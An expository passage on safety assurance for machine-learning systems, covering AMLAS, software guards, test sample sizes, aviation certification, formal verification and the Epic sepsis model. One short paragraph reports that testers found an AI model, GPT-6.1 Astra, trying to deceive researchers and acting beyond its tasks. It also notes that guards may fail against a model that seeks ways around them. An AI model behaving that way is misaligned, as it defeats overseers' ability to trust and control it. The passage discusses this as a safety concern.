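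The limit of 5% should come from the same analysis. Suppose the doctors estimate that, of every 100 patients whose collapsed lung gets no flag, one comes to serious harm while the X-ray waits, and the hospital will tolerate at most two such harms a year. The hospital sees ten collapsed lungs a day, or 3,650 a year. The miss rate *m* must therefore satisfy 3,650 × *m* × 0.01 ≤ 2, so it can be at most about 5.5%, which the hospital rounds down to 5%.

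By the same estimate, about 36 patients a year would come to harm without the tool, so a limit of two is a large improvement. But the estimate of one in 100 is the weakest number in the calculation. It depends on how long X-rays wait, and the tool changes that because every false alarm pushes the remaining X-rays further back in the queue.

### How severity sets the strength of the evidence

Engineers use integrity levels to match the evidence to the possible harm. ISO/IEC/IEEE define an integrity level as the degree of confidence that a system meets a particular claim about reducing a risk. Each level has requirements, and meeting them gives that degree of confidence. One authority defines the levels and requirements, and an independent one certifies that a system complies.

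An integrity level is closely related to the likelihood that the claim is true, but the two are different. As the hospital's ten-day count showed, more cases can justify more confidence even when the estimate stays the same. ISO/IEC/IEEE concede that confidence can be subjective and that the relevant communities have not agreed on what "integrity" means here.

Here is how a hospital might set levels for three uses of the hypothetical tool:

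| Use | Effect of a miss | Evidence the hospital might demand |
|---|---|---|
| Flags move X-rays up a queue that radiologists clear every few hours | A delay of a few hours | The makers' test results and a short local trial |
| Flags decide which X-rays wake the radiologist on call at night | A delay until morning | An independent test at each hospital, and a guard |
| No radiologist reads an X-ray without a flag | Nobody finds the collapse until the patient gets worse | Far more than tests on stored X-rays, and a much lower limit than 5% |

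In the last case, more confidence in the 5% figure would not help, because a tool that met the limit could still leave about 180 collapsed lungs a year unread at this one hospital. A team that only adds tests may become very sure of a miss rate that is too high. Severe harm can therefore call for a stricter limit as well as stronger evidence that the tool meets it.

The level can also determine which methods a team uses. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems and recommends different techniques for meeting them depending on how critical the system is.

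### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for getting from hazards to evidence about a model. A team using it works through six stages alongside development and returns to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. At each stage, the team produces evidence and fills in a template for part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

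Scoping determines what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. Paterson and colleagues start with how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames it will capture of each and how much distance it needs to brake. This leads to a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres. The figure is similar to the X-ray tool's, but a single error matters much less because the car captures many frames of each sign, while the tool may get only one image of each patient. Scoping produces descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component, along with the component's safety requirements. None of these depends on the component using machine learning.

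In the second stage, the team translates those requirements into terms that developers can apply to a model. The team needs at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness, meaning that the model still performs well when conditions vary. In the example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when the signs are damaged. The team then checks, with domain experts or simulations, whether a model that met these requirements would make the car safe. The stage produces the machine-learning requirements and the results of that check.

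Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance, yet mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and errors of position into one. A detector might reach 0.90 with few false alarms while still missing too many signs. They recognise this and expect developers to show that the threshold satisfies each of the original safety requirements. The X-ray tool's makers would do better to treat misses and false alarms separately from the start. For robustness, they might require the 5% limit to hold for patients lying down as well as standing, and for small collapses as well as large ones.

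Data management comes third because, in machine learning, the data largely replace a detailed specification. The team writes requirements for four properties:

- relevance: the data resemble what the system will meet in use
- completeness: they cover the conditions named in the robustness requirements
- accuracy: the labels and measurements are right
- balance: each category has enough examples

In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not appear on British roads. There are also too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The X-ray tool would have a similar problem if stored images were taken after a doctor had put in a chest drain. A model might learn to recognise the drain, which does not help with untreated patients.

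This stage produces the data requirements and their justification, a log of how the team obtained the data, and the results of checks on the four properties. It also produces three separate datasets. Developers use the first to build the model and the second to test it internally. The third is reserved for verification, and developers have no access to it.

During model learning, the developers keep a log of what they tried and why. They train many candidate models, test them internally and choose among those that meet the requirements, usually by trading misses against false alarms. The evidence is the chosen model, the log and the internal test results. Without the log, a later assessor could not learn that the developers had, for instance, tried 40 models and kept one that scored best by chance.

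Verification then tests the chosen model on data its developers have not used. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be difficult, with extra examples from the edges of the expected conditions and from combinations such as fog with low light. For some small models, a mathematical proof can also show that slight changes to an image will not alter the model's output. This stage produces the test results, any proofs and a justification for the choice of data.

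The makers can use difficult data to find weaknesses, but they also need a representative sample to estimate how often the tool fails in ordinary use. If half the test X-rays show tiny collapses, which are rare among the hospitals' patients, the miss rate in the test will be too high to compare with the 5% in the claim.

In the final stage, deployment, the team checks that the model still works inside the real system. In the car, a lighter software library stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own computer. The team produces a log of assumptions, a report comparing the real equipment with those assumptions, and an integration test plan with its results. It also plans how to monitor the model in use. For medical tools, the health service recommends that teams write a requirement about drift during the second stage and meet it during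 deployment.

Teams have used AMLAS on real problems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and the full process involves 34 items of evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe its use on a tool that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. New hazards with a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer were found only in use, when it became clear that the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

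These cases are good evidence that people can carry out the method, but weaker evidence that it makes systems safer, because they do not compare similar projects with and without it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS. They designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and they excluded large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), existing methods do not suit newer driving models that take instructions in words well. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says that AMLAS concentrates on development and has little supporting software.

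AMLAS also covers only the component, and Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with guidance on the wider system. Some engineers would put most of the effort into that wider system.

### Safe use before safe AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers try to make the AI model itself trustworthy ("safe AI") when they should be designing systems that stay safe even if the model is wrong ("safe use of AI").

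They argue that testing is not enough to justify trust in a critical system. Engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Engineers can know this about conventional software, but not about a neural network. Further training removes some of the network's faults but will always leave others, because there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. They therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box, checking it from outside while it runs, and arranging several layers of defence so that no single failure can cause an accident.

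Besides guards, the design can include fallbacks, which take over when the model fails, and diversity, meaning components that do the same job in different ways and so are less likely to fail together. Engineers used all of these long before modern AI. Railway signals, for example, turn to "stop" when certain faults occur.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) gives the example of a car whose cruise control uses AI to drive smoothly. If a separate system prevents collisions using radar and simple rules, the cruise control does not have to be safe. Its mistakes will make the car brake too often, but that is a reliability problem, and a claim of reliability needs much less rigorous evidence than a claim of safety.

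When an existing control system acts as the fallback for an AI and nothing else protects people, Winther and Fredriksen require engineers to support three claims:

1. The monitor notices that something is wrong and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The fallback can keep the system safe once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

### A guard for the X-ray tool

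The fallback for the invented X-ray tool is what the hospital did before it bought the tool, when radiologists read every X-ray in turn. The hospital could add a guard made of ordinary software with three rules:

1. If the patient's age, department or X-ray machine is outside the conditions of the claim, ignore the tool's answer and send the X-ray straight to a radiologist.
2. If the tool gives no answer within five minutes, treat the X-ray as flagged.
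3. If no radiologist has opened an X-ray within an hour, move it to the top of the queue.

Suppose a nurse X-rays a patient on the ward's portable machine at two o'clock. The claim does not cover that machine, so the first rule sends the image to a radiologist whatever the tool's answer. The tool then misses another patient's faint lung collapse on an image from an approved machine. Nothing in the file looks unusual, so the first two rules do nothing. At three o'clock the last rule moves the image to the top of the queue, and a radiologist finds the collapse. This guard limits the delay without having to recognise a collapsed lung, so it works for any kind of miss.

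This lowers the accuracy the model needs to keep patients safe. Suppose the one-hour rule cuts the share of unflagged patients who come to serious harm from one in 100 to one in 400. The hospital could then stay within its limit of two harms a year even if the tool missed about 22% of collapsed lungs. The hospital would still want the 5% limit, because a tool that misses a fifth of cases is not very useful, but patients' safety would no longer depend on meeting it.

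The hospital still has to support Winther and Fredriksen's three claims: that an hour is soon enough, that radiologists will find the collapse when they look, and that nothing can make the fallback fail. The third is the hardest to support. The hospital takes an average of 21 X-rays an hour, and more at busy times. If radiologists fall behind, the last rule moves nearly every X-ray to the top of the queue, and the order no longer shows which to read first.

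Radiologists may also look less carefully at unflagged X-rays. Winther and Fredriksen's paper leaves out interaction between people and AI, which is where this design is most vulnerable. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, reports in *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* that many companies rely on people to watch an AI system and step in when it fails, although research shows that people are poor at this. A hospital should test how well its radiologists read unflagged X-rays before relying on them as the fallback.

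### Where guards fall short

The one-hour rule works because a patient can usually wait an hour. If the hospital had to catch a missed collapse within five minutes, the guard would have to examine the image, which simple rules cannot do. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI. They want that guard to be different from the main model and demonstrably more reliable, but showing this requires strong evidence about an AI model, which the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

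A second model would also help less than its own test results suggest. Suppose the tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs, or about 182 a year. Suppose also that a second model misses 10%, and that a radiologist immediately reviews any X-ray that either model flags. If the two models' misses were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, or about 18 a year. But if 4% of collapsed lungs are so faint that both models always miss them, and only the remaining misses are independent, both would miss about 4.1%, or 148 a year. The second model would then prevent only 34 misses a year instead of 164.

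In general, the chance that both models miss a case is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much their misses coincide. Shared training images, labels or starting models tend to increase it. The hospital can estimate the covariance only by running both models on the same cases, and it needs many cases because joint misses are rare. The second model also adds false alarms. If each model raises them on 10% of X-rays without a collapse, independently of the other, the daily total rises from 49 to about 93.

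General-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out many kinds of task on a computer, are difficult to guard for a different reason. A radiologist can usually say whether a lung has collapsed, but there may be no agreed answer to whether an agent has written a good letter or done useful research. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the standard for such work as "I know it when I see it", which is hard to program into a guard. They add that an agent can also cause harm by succeeding, for example by helping a criminal find a flaw in someone's software. A guard can still limit an agent's actions, such as how much money it spends, without judging the quality of its work.

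### The case for making the model trustworthy

People who want to make the model itself trustworthy can reply that these difficulties arise in the cases that matter most. If only AI can tell whether an answer is right, the evidence has to be about AI, whether that AI is in the main system or the monitor. Winther and Fredriksen agree that a system whose safety depends on its AI needs evidence about that AI in particular. They also admit that a monitor limits how clever the system can be, because it rejects any answer that breaks its rules, even one better than the fallback's.

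A further reply is that a guard may work well against random errors but badly against a model that looks for ways around it. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its tasks. If a model behaves like that, its developers have good reason to try to change the behaviour as well as contain it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem", but they also describe work to improve models as welcome and necessary, though insufficient. In an earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they accept that both approaches are necessary because so many guards depend on AI to perceive their surroundings. The disagreement is mostly about which approach should come first and get most of the money.

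For the invented X-ray tool, the guard should come first. The one-hour rule is cheap, it protects patients from every kind of miss, and the hospital can test it in an afternoon. The makers still need evidence about the model, because the guard cannot make the model's flags useful. With a general-purpose agent, both kinds of evidence are weaker, so its developers should claim less. A guard can support the claim that "the agent cannot spend more than £100 without a person's approval", but the claim that "the agent makes sound purchasing decisions" depends on the model, and on somebody first defining a sound decision.

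## Verification: testing the system against its specification

To verify a claim such as "the tool misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs", a team must turn it into checks that the tool could fail. Most of these checks are tests, and the figures in the claim determine how many cases a test needs. Checking a 5% limit takes only a few dozen cases, but confirming that failures are very rare takes more testing than anyone could carry out. Aviation engineers therefore also rely on evidence about how programmers built the software. Much of that evidence comes from reading the code, and nobody can read a trained neural network in the same way.

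### From a requirement to a recorded result

The team first gives each requirement a criterion, meaning a result that would count as a pass. It then chooses a method, runs the check and records what happened. For the invented X-ray tool and its guard, part of the plan might look like this:

| Requirement | Criterion | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists labelled every training image | Two names on every record | Review |
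| The tool misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs | No miss in 59 cases | Test |
| The tool flags at most 10% of X-rays without a collapsed lung | At most 37 flags in 490 cases | Test |
| The guard sends images from unapproved machines straight to a radiologist | It does so for every such machine in the hospital | Test |
| Radiologists keep up when the hospital is busy | They open every X-ray within 75 minutes on a night with twice the usual number | Simulation |
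| A slight change in brightness does not remove a flag | No such change exists for any of 20 chosen X-rays | Formal proof |

Reviewers inspect the system without running it, while testers run it on chosen inputs. A simulation replaces the system's surroundings with a model, so a hospital can see how the system handles a busy night without endangering anyone. A formal proof shows mathematically that the system meets its specification for every input of a given kind, including untested ones.

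A single wrong answer from the guard reveals a bug, because the guard is ordinary software with a right answer for every input. The model is allowed to miss up to 5% of collapsed lungs, so one miss does not show that it breaks the requirement, and the testers have to count misses and allow for chance.

The record should give the exact versions of the model and the guard, the test cases, the result for each case and any departure from the plan. If the makers report only "59 out of 59", a later assessor cannot tell whether they left out two awkward images.

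### What the ISO/IEC specifications ask for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) is a technical specification that applies existing international software testing standards to AI. It requires teams to follow the general standards for test processes and test documents. They must also choose a suitable treatment for each risk that testing can reduce, giving priority to the largest risks. ISO/IEC hold that teams can both test for risks and test against requirements, since missing a requirement is itself a major risk in most projects.

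Software testers usually start with small units of code, then check that the units work together, then test the whole system, and finally ask whether its users accept it. For AI, ISO/IEC add two levels after the unit tests: data quality testing and model testing. For the X-ray tool, a unit test might check the code that loads an image. Data quality testing would look for wrong labels, and model testing would count misses. An integration test would check that the flag reaches the right patient's record.

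The specification also uses the confusing machine-learning term "validation data" for the data developers use to compare candidate models. Comparing models has little to do with checking that a system meets its users' needs. Like AMLAS, the specification requires test data to be separate from validation data.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026) covers verification and validation more broadly, but it was still listed as a draft in August 2026. The first version went to a vote in the summer of 2025 and back to the committee that October. The second reached the formal approval stage in February 2026.

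The first version covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, all of which ISO/IEC present as complements to testing. Teams can use formal methods from early in a project, but simulation has to wait for a prototype. ISO/IEC recommend simulation for machines such as self-driving cars because testing them on real roads is dangerous and the hardest situations seldom arise there. Analysis can also suggest further tests. If most of the images the X-ray tool misses are of patients lying down, the testers can collect more images of that kind.

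The boundary between these methods and testing is unclear, however. ISO/IEC state that the methods do not involve testing, yet their examples of evaluation include user acceptance testing. In NIST's scheme, testing is one method of evaluation. A team that uses both documents should define "testing" and "evaluation" in its own test plan.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the X-ray tool misses a share *p* of collapsed lungs, and the testers draw *n* cases at random. The tool catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a tool that only just breaks the limit to pass at most one time in 20. The testers therefore need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, and taking logarithms gives the smallest test that will do:

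*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 5%, this is 58.4, so the testers need 59 cases without a miss. Only X-rays that show a collapsed lung count towards the 59. The hospital takes 500 X-rays a day and finds ten such cases among them, so collecting 59 would take about six days and 2,950 X-rays.

The testers can allow a miss if they use more cases. They add the probability of exactly one miss, *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and look for the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 0.05. The same method works for two misses. The last two columns show how often a good tool would pass:

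| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the tool misses 2% | Chance of passing if the tool misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

A tool at the 5% limit has about the same chance of passing any of the three tests, but the smallest test fails many good tools. A tool that misses only 2% easily meets the claim, yet it would fail the 59-case test 70% of the time. Makers who believe their tool is good should therefore want a larger test, although it costs more.

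The testers have to choose a row before they see any results. Suppose they plan for 59 cases, find one miss, and then continue to 93 because that row allows one miss. A tool that misses 5% of cases can then pass in two ways, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

A test for false alarms has to allow some, since everyone expects them. One day's 490 X-rays without a collapsed lung are enough to test the 10% limit. If the tool flags no more than 37 of them, or 7.6%, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 10%.

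These calculations assume that the cases are independent and representative. Validation checks whether the stored X-rays resemble the ones the hospital will take, but testers can check independence straight away. If the 59 images come from only 20 patients, and the tool always gives the same answer for every image of a patient, the test has only 20 independent cases. Passing it would rule out only miss rates above 14%.

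Repeated attempts also weaken a test. A tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test. If the makers try ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Makers who repair a tool after it fails should therefore test it on new cases.

Factories use similar arithmetic when they inspect a sample to decide whether to accept a batch of goods.

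### Failures too rare to test for

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the number of cases is roughly 3/*p*. A limit ten times as strict therefore requires about ten times as many cases. Suppose the invented hospital wants to stop reading unflagged X-rays and sets a limit of one miss in 10,000 collapsed lungs. It would need 29,956 cases without a miss, which would take more than eight years to collect.

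Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Strictly, the result would apply only to the version of the software that drove those miles.

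Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather evidence about them much sooner. It needs about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches human drivers, by Kalra and Paddock's method. But engineers can't draw conclusions about deaths from a low injury rate unless they assume that a self-driving car's crashes are no more deadly than a human driver's. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would break that assumption.

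Aviation engineers usually aim for an even stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no realistic number of copies running at once would make such a test practical.

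They also rejected a popular way around the problem, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The combination would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently. But experiments had found that different programmers make some of the same mistakes, and showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

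Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no other information should believe after watching a system run for *t* hours without a failure. If the observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that the system survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. By the same reasoning, a tool that has just caught 59 collapsed lungs in a row has only about an even chance of catching all of the next 59.

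An observer can justify more confidence by starting with good reasons to trust the system, such as a simple design or a long record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought such reasons help but fall far short of justifying a failure rate of one in a billion. Airliners have since flown for decades with critical software and very few accidents caused by it. That record does not refute their argument, which concerns what anyone could justify before the software entered service.

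### Why a trained network defeats code coverage

Aviation engineers supplement tests by checking how programmers got from the requirements to the code. American and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C for this purpose. For critical software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and trace the code back to a requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

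Measuring coverage works well for the X-ray tool's guard. Suppose the guard contains the instruction "if the patient is under 18, ignore the tool's answer", and all the test patients are adults. The coverage report would show that this instruction never took effect, so the testers would add a child to the test patients.

The method fails for the model because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. One X-ray of a healthy chest would be enough, even if the tool had never been tested on a collapsed lung. Testers could instead count which neurons become strongly active, but they still would not know which requirement a less active neuron was supposed to serve.

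Engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it meets, but they cannot do this for a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because training sets them. No requirement explains why one weight among millions is 0.37. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, reviewed the existing standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Collins Aerospace and two helicopter makers, the review concluded that the traditional methods are not enough by themselves. These methods still apply to the ordinary code that loads a network and does its arithmetic.

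### What aviation regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. Its purpose is to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has never seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its main objectives, which replace the older evidence roughly as follows:

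| Question | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this behaviour come from? | A trace from requirements to code | A record from the raw data through each training run to the final model |
| Did the checks cover enough? | Structural coverage | Checks that the data are complete, correctly labelled and suited to the operating conditions |
| Will it work on new inputs? | Tests written from the requirements | Tests on independent data, with a numerical bound on how well the model generalises |
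| Is the installed version sound? | Tests on the aircraft's computer | Evidence that converting the model for that computer did not make it worse |

A bound on generalisation limits how badly a model can do on inputs from the same source as its data. Passing the 59-case test gives a simple bound, because it shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Developers can also derive bounds from a model's complexity and its training results, but for large networks these are often too loose to be useful.

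A training record is weaker evidence than a trace from code to requirements in one respect. An engineer who traces a line of code to a requirement can see why the line is there. A training record lets someone reproduce a model and perhaps find the training images that caused a fault, but it does not explain what the model does with a particular X-ray.

Aviation software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude learned components from levels A and B, and accept only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

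EASA is still developing its rules and guidance for AI. In November 2025, it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first part of a two-stage proposal according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described them as a proposal. The second issue of its technical guidance dates from March 2024. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds models that learn by trial and error and systems that may operate with no person present.

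SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that adds a machine learning stage between the design of the whole system and the existing rules for software and hardware. In this stage, engineers treat the models and the code that prepares their data as a single unit with its own requirements. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only levels C and below, and only models that stop learning before use. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of publishing in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

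Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as a model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets those requirements.

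The FAA has already tried this case by case. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its advice. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, along with its training data and test results. The two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The case shows that the FAA can approve a learned component, but because the function was at level D, it reveals little about how the FAA would judge a more dangerous one.

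The FAA is right that a careful process does not prove that a model works. Testing the model can provide much of the evidence needed at level C, where aviation's usual target for the corresponding type of failure is less than one per 100,000 flight hours. Testers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred realistic simulators could run in about four months. At level A, the test would take three billion hours, so regulators would have to depend heavily on evidence about the process or the design, and that evidence is weakest for neural networks.

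### What a proof can show about a neural network

To prove something about a network, an engineer first writes a property with two parts, such as "if an image differs from this X-ray by at most 1% in brightness, the tool flags it". ISO/IEC explain how to check such a property with a solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The engineer gives the solver three things:

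- the condition on the input, here the permitted range of brightness
- the network, written out as equations
- the opposite of the desired result, here "the tool does not flag the image"

If the solver finds an image that satisfies all three, the image is a counterexample. If it proves that no such image exists, the property is true for every image in the range.

A neural network's size makes it difficult to verify. In a common design, each neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A solver checking the network against its specification may have to consider both possibilities for every neuron, which means 2³⁰⁰ combinations for a network of 300 neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

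Katz and colleagues (2017) used the Reluplex solver to check neural networks that researchers had built as an experimental replacement for the collision-avoidance system of unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that under certain conditions most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The solver found a counterexample to another property.

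Faster methods lose some precision. Abstract interpretation tracks the range of values each neuron can take instead of the exact values. Suppose two neurons always produce the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges can only place it between −1 and 1. The method therefore cannot prove that the answer stays below 0.5, even though this is true. An engineer can refine the ranges and try again, but this takes more computing time.

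Researchers have applied such methods to much larger networks. The 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools had to prove that its answer would stay the same under slight changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. A network's size is therefore a poor measure of how much has been proved about it. A proof that covers changes to one pixel of a huge network's input may be easier to obtain but less useful than a proof that covers every approaching aircraft for a small network.

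Proofs about images are also limited because nobody can define a collapsed lung as a formula over pixels. The makers of the X-ray tool could prove that its answer stays the same under small changes to each of 59 chosen X-rays, but this would not guarantee its answer for a sixtieth patient. If the tool misses a collapsed lung in one image, a proof might only show that it also misses it in every slightly darker version. Some proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they may not hold on the hospital's computer, which rounds its numbers.

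NIST states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable" because such models are hard to break down into parts that an evaluator could check one at a time. Large language models can have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16, and no formula defines a helpful or honest answer.

The guard is much better suited to proof. An engineer could prove that the X-ray tool's guard moves every unopened X-ray to the top of the queue after an hour, whatever answer the model gives. The proof would require no knowledge of how the model works, and it would still hold if the makers replaced the model but kept the same guard.

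## Validation: testing whether the system suits its real use

The invented X-ray tool could pass every check in its verification plan and still not meet the hospital's needs. Its specification may set the wrong requirement, like the one that a tool could meet without flagging any X-rays. Its makers may have tested it on images that differ from the hospital's. Or radiologists may use the flags in ways the makers did not expect. A faulty specification can come into wide use before anyone notices the fault, as happened with a model for predicting sepsis.

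### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

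Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes during these stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

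Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, but hospitals wanted warnings about patients whose sepsis clinicians had not yet recognised.

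Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The model may well have met its specification, but that specification described something of little use to a hospital.

A study at one hospital cannot show how the model performed elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found poor performance in two county emergency departments. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Its performance therefore varied from worse than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, to as good as Epic had reported, so each hospital needed to check it locally.

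Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using scores from live operation. It beat the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each:

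| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four had tuned the model to their own patients, yet Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's alert score of 37.

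The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

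### Sampling from the place of use

Validation starts with a written description of who will use the system, on which cases, and what they will do with its answers. In *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), an article from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said nobody can evaluate a system without "absolute clarity about the exact use case". For the invented X-ray tool, writing this description might reveal that emergency doctors also see the flags at night, although the makers had only radiologists in mind.

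The hospital should then collect every X-ray from its own machines over a period, including the blurred ones, because a colleague who picks out "good examples" will tend to pick easy ones. Two radiologists should read the X-rays without seeing the tool's answers.

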